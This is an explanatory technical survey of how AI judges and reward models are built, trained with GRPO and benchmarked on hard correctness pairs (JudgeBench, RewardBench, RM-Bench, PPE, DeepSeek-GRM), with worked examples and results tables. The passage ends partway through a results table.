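# Reasoning judges and generative reward models on hard correctness comparisons

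## How AI judges compare two answers

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates language models' answers, usually by choosing the better of two. Developers use judges to compare models, select one answer from many, and produce scores for training new models. These uses depend on the judge being right, especially where people cannot easily check. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that on difficult questions, crowdworkers short of time may favour the longer or more plausible-looking answer, so human votes are no longer a usable standard.

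Tan and colleagues reported that many strong models of 2024 did only slightly better than guessing on the difficult pairs they had assembled. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that by late 2026 the best reasoning judges, which write a long chain of thought before giving a verdict, chose correctly in about 93–95% of the same pairs. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the reasoning itself, and which comparisons stay hard even with it. Subramanian also points out that developers may call a judge thousands of times per batch, and long reasoning is slow and expensive at that volume.

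### One pair, three systems

Suppose one model, the generator, writes two answers to the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?"

- **Answer A:** There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. A number divisible by both is a multiple of 24, and there are 4 of those. The total is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
- **Answer B:** There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. A number divisible by both is a multiple of 12, and there are 8 of those. The total is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

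Answer B is right. The number 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24, so answer A subtracts too few. The question is easy, but the two answers are like a hard pair in that only one is correct and they look so similar that a judge has to check the content to tell which.

A scalar reward model outputs one number for each answer and no text, and the answer with the higher number wins. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores an existing reward model gave to three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct sentence, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

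A judge that answers immediately reads the question and both answers in one prompt and outputs "A" or "B". It may well get this pair right, since the mistake is common. But it has to do any checking inside the network before it outputs the first word, and it can't write down intermediate results. This limitation matters little for a three-line count but presumably much more for a two-page proof.

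A reasoning judge gets the same prompt but writes out its reasoning before it decides. It could solve the problem itself and get 33, or try the number 12 and see that answer A's second step fails, and then choose B. But a judge that makes the 24-for-12 mistake in its own solution will get 37 and wrongly confirm answer A. One remedy is to give the judge a reference answer, a solution written separately by a person or another model, and have it compare results.

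### Kinds of reward model

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select the best answer. In best-of-N selection, a generator writes N answers and the reward model or judge picks one.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe how developers usually build a scalar reward model. They take a language model, put a layer that outputs a single number at its end, and train it on pairs in which people or automatic checks have marked one answer as better. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

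exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If answer A scores 3.1 and answer B scores 3.0, the model gives A a 52.5% probability of being better. That probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A score of 4.48 therefore has no meaning by itself.

A generative reward model writes text, such as a critique of the answer, and takes its score or choice from that text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places a semi-scalar kind between scalar and generative models, which writes a critique and produces a separate number. The paper focuses on repeated sampling. A scalar model generally returns the same number for the same answer, so running it again adds nothing. A generative model can write a different critique on each run, so one can sample k judgments and combine them by vote or by adding up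 the scores (voting@k). If each score is a whole number from 1 to 10, eight samples add up to between 8 and 80, which gives finer distinctions than a single judgment.

Terminology varies between papers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls scalar models discriminative and divides generative models into those that write critiques and those whose score is the probability of a word such as "yes". The second kind need not write any reasoning, so a judge called "generative" does not necessarily think. The paper also distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole answer, from process reward models, which score each step. A good process reward model would mark down the second sentence of answer A but not the first.

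Judges can also be pairwise, comparing two answers together, or pointwise, scoring each answer alone. (Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek use "pointwise" more loosely, for a model that may read several answers in one prompt but gives each its own score.) In the example, seeing both answers helps because the disagreement between 24 and 12 shows the judge where to look. However, a pairwise verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Scoring each answer alone avoids this problem but can end in a tie.

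*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) describes cases in which a judge's forced choice between two answers looks decisive even though their average pointwise scores hardly differ. It also treats stability over repeated trials as a separate property, since a judge can reverse its verdict when given the same prompt again.

### Training a judge with GRPO

Developers can train a judge to reason by rewarding it for correct verdicts. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO, an older method, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with their average.

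Suppose the prompt is the pair above and the judge writes four judgments. One ends in the verdict B and gets a reward of 1; three end in A and get 0. The advantage of each judgment is

(its reward − the mean reward of the group) / the standard deviation of the group.

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct judgment has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the words of the correct judgment more probable and those of the other three less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from shifting those probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. These figures use the population standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root gives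 advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

If all four judgments agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the verdicts, so the useful training pairs are those it gets right only some of the time. Among those pairs, dividing by the standard deviation favours groups that are mostly right or mostly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this side effect. In a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, a single correct output has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct output when half the group is correct.

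If a judge's reward depends only on its verdict, a guess between two answers is rewarded half of the time, and a judgment with muddled reasoning that happens to end in B gets the same 1.73 as a sound one. The original formula also divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so each token of a wrong 1,000-token judgment receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong 100-token judgment. *OR Else* credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying a bias that can favour longer outputs. If a judge's thinking grows longer during training, that alone does not show that the extra length helps.

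### Scoring rules and chance levels

The simplest way to measure a pairwise judge is to show it each pair once, with the answers in random order, and count how often it picks the correct one. A judge that picks at random gets 50%, and so does one that always picks the first answer, provided the correct answer comes first in half of the cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) now shows every pair in both orders so that this condition holds. In an earlier version, the correct answer always came first, and most judges got a perfect score on the benchmark's main measure solely because of that layout.

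Position-consistent accuracy is stricter because a pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders. The coin-flipping judge scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and the judge that always says "A" scores 0%. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order would score 49% if its errors in the two orders were independent. They rarely are, because a pair that is easy in one order tends to be easy in the other. The same judge can score anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much its errors overlap, so no formula converts one score into the other.

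In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the same judges under both rules on one set of pairs, PPE Correctness. The table shows two of these judges next to the imaginary ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small general model with no special training as a judge, and J1-Llama-70B is a larger model that the team trained with GRPO.

| Judge | Correct, one order | Correct, other order | Correct in both |
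|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer (half of the correct answers come first) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9% | 72.3% | 61.2% |

If the small Llama's verdicts in the two orders were unrelated, it would be right in both 29.6% of the time. Its actual rate is 30.2%, close to that figure. For J1-Llama-70B, the same calculation gives 52.7%, but the actual rate is well above that at 61.2%, so it gets many of the same pairs right in either order. Scores based on one order cannot be compared directly with scores that require a correct verdict in both. For J1-Llama-70B, the two scores are 72.9% and 61.2%, a gap of almost 12 points for the same judge. The literature mixes the two rules. Whitehouse and colleagues follow earlier work in using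 one random order for RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, and both orders for JudgeBench.

JudgeBench also accepts ties when it combines a judge's verdicts from the two answer orders. One correct verdict plus one tie counts as right, while two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the random baseline, but a judge that flips a coin and never declares a tie would get 25% under this rule. A judge that scores 50% is therefore better than guessing, though not by enough to be reliable. For the scalar reward models tested on the same pairs, 50% is the right baseline, because those models score each answer alone, so the order of the answers doesn't matter.

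Subramanian instead averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders. If a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 90% in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 65%, so the pair counts as right, although it would fail if the judge had to be right in both orders. Random guessing again scores 50%.

### Benchmarks that recur

RewardBench was the first widely used test of reward models. Lambert and colleagues collected 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and divided them into Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning sections. Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different instruction. Reasoning, the largest section, pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference mathematics solutions with incorrect model-written ones. A model scores a point when it rates the better answer higher, so random guessing would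 score 50%. The test is now too easy to distinguish strong judges on correctness. Tan and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97% on the mathematics and code pairs, and suspect that some of the material was in training data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on the question) and ties. In all but the last, the model must find the one right answer among four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. A judge that prefers the right answer to each wrong one 70% of the time, independently, ranks it above all three only 34% of the time. The ties domain covers questions with several valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should rate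 every valid answer above every invalid one without strong preferences among the valid ones.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The ranking also changed with the subject. Skywork's scalar reward model led overall with 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%. In mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%. An average over six domains can therefore hide differences in the ability needed to judge hard pairs.

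RM-Bench tests whether style misleads the judge. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the correct and incorrect answers, each in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the normal setting, both answers have the same style. In the easy setting, the correct answer is more elaborate, and in the hard setting, the wrong answer is. For the example above, the hard setting would compare a terse answer B with an answer A that has headings and a paragraph on inclusion and exclusion. Leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy in the hard setting, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

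Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has one part based on human votes and another, PPE Correctness, based on answers that a program can check. For PPE Correctness, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*) took questions from five existing tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Four fairly small models answered each question 32 times. The researchers generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. From each remaining set of answers, they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer in random order.

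Both answers in a PPE pair come from the same model, which made the errors unprompted. In RM-Bench's chat section, researchers had factual errors inserted deliberately. PPE's natural errors were hard to spot. The best system in the original tests averaged 69%, and none exceeded 63% on GPQA. A baseline that chose by verbosity averaged 46%, so length did not help identify the correct answer.

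## JudgeBench and the first reasoning models used as judges

In both JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, the wrong answers are mistakes that models made without being prompted to. PPE's answers came from four fairly small models, while Tan and colleagues took JudgeBench's from GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024. They kept only questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, reasoning that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

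### Building the pairs

The method works with any set of questions whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and the program marks every answer. The researchers discard questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question. For the knowledge category, they collected five answers to each of 1,400 exam questions. Of these questions, 347, about a quarter, had both correct and incorrect answers.

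Tan and colleagues took the correct and incorrect answers in each pair from the same model. Using two models would have been simpler, but a weak model's mistakes may be easy to spot, and a judge could go by writing style or favour its own answers. With a single generator, both answers have much the same style. They also have nearly the same length, averaging 562 tokens when correct and 561 when incorrect, so a preference for longer answers doesn't help a judge pick the correct one.

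An automatic check can reject a correct answer because of its format. In one question, GPT-4o had to identify the muscle most active when the lower jaw moves to the right and write the letter of its choice five times. It chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the automatic check found no valid answer. If that answer had been used as the incorrect one in a pair, a judge could have scored a point by noticing the typo. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers with the official solutions, and they dropped every answer on which it disagreed with the automatic check. The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers to the exam questions.

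The finished benchmark has 350 pairs.

| Category | Pairs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro: college-level multiple choice, 11 pairs from each of 14 disciplines |
| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar problems |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench: competition problems |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench: programming-contest problems |

The categories contain so few pairs that a single coding pair is worth 2.4 percentage points of a judge's coding score. To check whether the set was large enough, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge category to 770 pairs and retested six judges. The judges' ranking stayed the same, although GPT-4o's score fell from 50.7% to 46.5%.

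### What the scoring rule does to weak judges

JudgeBench counts a judgment as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Some of the 2024 judges therefore scored far below the 25% expected from coin flips. PandaLM, a small model fine-tuned for judging, declared a tie in 479 of 700 judgments and scored 13.1%. Mistral-7B, given a plain prompt and no option to tie, chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.4%. Such scores mostly reflect a failure to choose or a habit of choosing by position, and are weak evidence of whether the judge could recognise a mistake.

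The rule also complicates the comparison between judges and scalar reward models. The developer Skywork trained one of each from Llama-3.1-8B, and on JudgeBench the judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. The judge's sensitivity to order accounts for this gap. It never declared a tie, but its choice changed with the order of the responses on 18.9% of the pairs. With a single random order, it would have been right on about half of those pairs, raising its accuracy to 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's. Tan and colleagues conclude more generally that reward models tend to outperform fine-tuned and prompted judges, but the scores in their tables have different chance levels.

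### The first scores

Tan and colleagues used two main prompts. With the plain one, the judge must pick the better output without giving any explanation. With the other, taken from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the judge must first write its own answer to the question, then compare both candidates with it, correct their mistakes, and choose one of five verdicts, including a tie. The language models in the table below used the Arena-Hard prompt unless otherwise noted. The last five rows cover three reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of the OpenAI models appears at three settings of reasoning effort.

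| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Best scalar reward model (Skywork, 27B) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
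| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o scored 5.7 points higher when it wrote an answer first. It improved in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but got one fewer coding pair right. The five scalar reward models tested scored between 59% and 64% overall. Four of them got exactly half of the coding pairs right, which is what a reward model would get by guessing.

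The reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also wrote an analysis before its verdict when given the Arena-Hard prompt, and the limit of 4,096 tokens left room for a fairly long one. The table therefore compares short analysis on request with the long reasoning of models built for it. More text does not by itself make a better judge. ChatEval, in which two copies of GPT-4o debate the answers for up to four turns and then score them, reached only 34.0%. Ties may be part of the reason, because ChatEval averages the two copies' scores from 1 to 10.

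GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had selected questions on which it was unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, is a fairer baseline. o3-mini at high effort beat it by 16.6 points, compared with 24.3 points over GPT-4o. Even the smaller gap reflects every other difference between the two companies' models as well as the effect of reasoning. General models have since improved a great deal. In late 2026, Subramanian measured 84.4% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning switched off, though under a more lenient scoring rule.

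### What more effort changed

The three settings of o3-mini better isolate the effect of thinking, since the model and the prompt stay the same. The settings are labels, not token counts, so they don't show how much computation each extra point required. The next table converts the published percentages into the number of pairs o3-mini got wrong.

| Category | Pairs | Wrong, low effort | Wrong, medium effort | Wrong, high effort |
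|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 30 | 13 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Coding | 42 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 350 | 103 | 82 | 67 |

Going from low to high effort removed two thirds of o3-mini's errors in reasoning and all of its errors in coding, but only about an eighth of its errors in knowledge. At high effort, 50 of the 67 remaining errors were on knowledge pairs. Accuracy in mathematics also hardly changed, though it was already 84% at low effort, which left less room to improve. The perfect coding score comes from 42 pairs, and a judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all of them right about one time in twenty.

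The other models show a similar pattern. o3-mini at high effort beat GPT-4o by 40.5 points in coding and 35.7 in reasoning, but by only 16.9 in knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 16 points in reasoning and 29 in coding, but scored 3 points lower in knowledge. o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, also trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in knowledge, with 58.4%.

### Why recall might gain less than derivation

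A natural explanation is that a model can derive some answers from the question but must already know others. The count of multiples in the earlier example follows from the rules of arithmetic, but a model can't deduce an obscure person's birthday from a question about it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) formalize this argument in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They define an arbitrary fact as one that general patterns don't reveal, and argue that longer reasoning cannot add information about such a fact because reasoning only processes what is in the prompt and the trained model.

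The argument gives only an upper limit, and a model may perform well below it. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested 14 reasoning models, including o3-mini, on questions that required them to answer from memory. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Several models, including o3-mini, gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that an event had happened "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. If a judge reasons the same way about which of two answers has the right fact, longer reasoning may only make it more confident in its first guess.

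OpenAI's own figures show the contrast within a single model. In *simple evals*, its public collection of test results, o3 rose from 78.6% at low effort to 83.4% at high effort on GPQA, the science test, but went from 49.4% to 48.6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Before reasoning models were common, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) similarly found that on MMLU, the exam MMLU-Pro is based on, writing out a chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

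More recent experiments show that reasoning can help with recall after all. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Reasoning improved recall of simple facts in all three models. They then replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The share of correct answers still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model evidently used the extra computation even though the repeated sentence carried no information. On the first set, the benefit increased with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

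Filler never helped as much as real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the remaining benefit to related facts that the model recalls before answering. When they gave the model a short list of the facts from its own reasoning and switched reasoning off, it recovered most of the gain. But reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts that it has stored but cannot produce directly. For example, a model that can't immediately answer where the band Oasis played its first show might do so after recalling the band's early years in Manchester.

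Models may also not use their reasoning well to recall facts. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia-style questions, but the same instruction didn't help in mathematics, where models already reason step by step. Reinforcement learning on recall questions improved recall further.

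These results are consistent if some thinking helps a model find a fact and further thinking adds little. Zhao and colleagues note that models can do better with thinking than without it, but that the gains level off as thinking increases. o3-mini already reasons at low effort, so comparing its three effort settings shows the effect of additional thinking, and we would expect only a small gain on knowledge questions.

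Still, this explanation of the JudgeBench scores is an inference, because all of these experiments tested models that answer questions, not judges. A judge sees the correct fact in one of the two answers and only has to recognise it, which could be easier than recalling it. The knowledge category also includes physics and chemistry, where many questions call for a calculation, and each discipline contributes only 11 pairs. All, some or none of the seven pairs that o3-mini gained in this category could be calculations. Errors in the official answers would also hold down the score, however good the judge. A breakdown by discipline, or better by whether each question needs a derivation, would test the explanation directly.

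### Solving a problem and judging its answers

Checking a solution should be easier than finding one, especially when one of the two solutions given is correct. Tan and colleagues tested this on four general models by comparing each model's accuracy at solving the JudgeBench questions with its accuracy as a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt.

| Model | Overall: solver / judge | Coding: solver / judge | Mathematics: solver / judge |
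|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 58.9% / 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 67.9% / 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 37.5% / 64.3% |

Three of the four models judged about as accurately as they solved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged somewhat better. The averages hide large differences in opposite directions. Every model was better at solving the coding problems than at judging solutions to them, by between 14 and 38 points. In mathematics every model was better at judging, although for Llama the difference is a single pair. (The published table gives Llama's solver 63.3% in mathematics and 67.9% in reasoning. With 56 and 98 questions those percentages are possible only the other way round, so the two entries have probably changed places, and the table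 above corrects this.)

The closeness of the solver and judge scores is less striking for GPT-4o than for the other models. The questions were selected because GPT-4o gets them right only some of the time, so its solver score was expected to be near the middle. Guessing also gives a solver almost no correct answers on most of these problems, but it gives a judge a score of 25%. Equal scores therefore don't mean equal skill, and if anything the judges did worse than the table suggests.

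Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a pair is closely tied to the ability to solve the problem. The prompt probably contributes to this, because it has the judge solve the problem first, and a wrong solution can then lead to a wrong verdict. This suggests that reasoning models may judge better partly because they solve more of the problems. The experiment can't confirm this, since none of the four models was a reasoning model.

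The researchers suggest that the results for coding and mathematics differ because logical errors are easier to identify in mathematics. The form of the answers may also matter. A mathematics answer usually ends in a number or expression that the judge can compare with its own. Two correct programs can look quite different, and a one-character difference can make a program fail, so the judge has to trace what each program does on inputs it must think up itself. Long reasoning leaves room for this tracing, which would explain why o3-mini at high effort made no errors in coding, the category in which general models judged worst relative to their own ability.

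### Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Selecting questions based on GPT-4o's mistakes makes the benchmark harder for GPT-4o than for other judges. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. Claude was more consistent, giving both correct and incorrect answers to only 233 of the 1,400 exam questions. The resulting set has 270 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 51 in reasoning, 34 in mathematics and 31 in coding.

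| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | −19.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first place to third, behind GPT-4o and narrowly behind Llama-3.1-70B. The second set has a larger share of knowledge pairs, but that would have lowered Claude's score by only about half a point if its accuracy in each category had stayed the same. A preference for its own writing can't be the cause, because Claude wrote both answers in every pair. The drop most likely comes from the selection itself, which removes the questions Claude reliably gets right and leaves those it is also less reliable at judging.

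All the other judges also scored lower on Claude's pairs. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude was the stronger reasoner and that its mistakes were harder to detect. GPT-4o's result supports this interpretation, since it did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, even though it no longer had the handicap of judging its own answers. In 2026, Subramanian tested four newer judges that answer without reasoning, and all of them scored lower on the Claude-written pairs.

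A JudgeBench score thus depends on which model wrote the answers. The 44.8% is the more relevant figure for a developer who has one model write several answers and then pick the best, because the model is then judging its own answers. The original comparison included no reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether long reasoning would have narrowed Claude's 19.5-point drop.

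## DeepSeek-GRM: a reward model that writes principles and critiques

The reasoning models that did well on JudgeBench were general problem solvers, whereas DeepSeek-GRM is a generative reward model trained specifically to judge. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained it from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, to score answers to any kind of question, including those with no single correct answer. With repeated sampling, it had the best average score of the systems they compared. But on pairs where one answer is objectively correct, it did worse than a scalar reward model trained from the same base.

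### Principles, critiques and scores

Given a question and its candidate answers, DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that question, usually with percentage weights. For one programming question, it gave 40% of the weight to computing the right sequence, 30% to readable code, 20% to special cases and 10% to efficiency. It then writes a critique of each answer and finally gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The model generates these scores as text, and no program calculates them from the weights.

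Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help an untrained judge. Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it wrote its own principles. It rose to 68.0% when the model used GPT-4o's principles, filtered to keep only those that had led to the right verdict. The filtering used the correct labels, so a judge could not do it alone. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, even the filtered principles added only 1.2 points.

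### Training in two stages

The training method is called Self-Principled Critique Tuning. In its first stage, rejective fine-tuning, an existing DeepSeek model writes three judgments for each training item. The researchers discard judgments with a wrong verdict. They also drop any item for which all three verdicts are right, because it is too easy. The new model then learns to imitate the remaining judgments.

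Some items are so hard that the model rarely judges them correctly in three attempts. For these, the researchers can also tell the model which answer is best and keep its judgment if its scores agree with the hint. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique when given the hint, especially on reasoning tasks.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using four judgments per item. The reward for a judgment is

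- +1 if the best answer gets a higher score than every other answer;
- −1 otherwise.

A tie therefore counts as a failure, and scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as scores of 10 and 1. Using −1 instead of 0 for failures doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The principles and critiques affect the reward only through the final scores.

The two stages took 34.8 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, or about 4,450 GPU-hours. The table shows what each part contributed. "Overall" is the average of four benchmarks: RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

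| Version of the 27B model | Overall | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| First stage only | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without the first stage's judgments | 68.7% | 59.4% |
| Both stages | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| Both stages, without principles | 67.5% | 58.2% |

Either stage alone gives most of the overall gain. But on PPE Correctness, the full method adds only 2 points, and reinforcement learning adds just 0.2 points to the first stage. It helped more with the easier correctness pairs in RewardBench's Reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.8%. The model's judgments also lengthened most in that section. Oddly, removing the mathematics pairs from the training data lowered the score by 7.9 points on Chat Hard but only 1.3 on Reasoning.

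### Adding up votes and filtering critiques

At test time, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same item k times, with the answers shuffled each time. If S(i, j) is the score of answer i in judgment j, the final score of the answer is

S*(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k).

A second model, the meta reward model, can filter the judgments before the scores are added. It is a scalar model that reads the question, the answers and one judgment. Liu and colleagues trained it with binary cross-entropy to predict whether the judgment's verdict is correct. If the model assigns probability p to the verdict being correct, the loss is −log p when the verdict is correct and −log(1 − p) when it is incorrect. By default, the vote counts only the half of the judgments that the meta reward model scores highest.

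In an example from Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM judged two short programs three times. The programs differ in one formula, and the first program gets the wrong result because its formula has an extra term.

| Judgment | Score of the wrong program | Score of the correct program | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

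In the first critique, DeepSeek-GRM wrongly found a mistake in both programs, which led to a tie. In the other two, it identified the extra term. The meta reward model gave the first judgment by far the lowest score, though the correct program wins the vote whether or not that judgment is counted.

Filtering can change the result because the method adds scores instead of counting votes. Suppose four judgments give answers A and B scores of 9–3, 6–7, 5–7 and 6–7. Three of the four favour B, but A wins on total score, 26 to 24. If the filter keeps only the last two judgments, B wins 14 to 11.

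The meta reward model's training labels depend on whether the verdict is correct, not on whether the critique is sound, so a judgment with a bad critique is labelled good if its verdict is right. The model is also given both answers, so it could learn to pick the better one itself and favour judgments that agree.

### Strong on average, weaker on correctness

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, from Gemma-2-27B on compatible data.

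| System | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with meta reward model | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |

The scalar model's average is low largely because it did poorly on safety. On RMB's harmlessness pairs it scored 51.0%, close to guessing, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1% with a single judgment. On PPE Correctness the scalar model was 6.9 points ahead of a single DeepSeek-GRM judgment, and voting over 32 judgments closed less than a tenth of that gap. Most of that small gain came from the first eight votes, which brought the score to 60.3%.

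The results by subject show where DeepSeek-GRM falls behind.

| System | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 64.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 65.5% | 69.4% | 56.0% | 49.9% | 61.0% |
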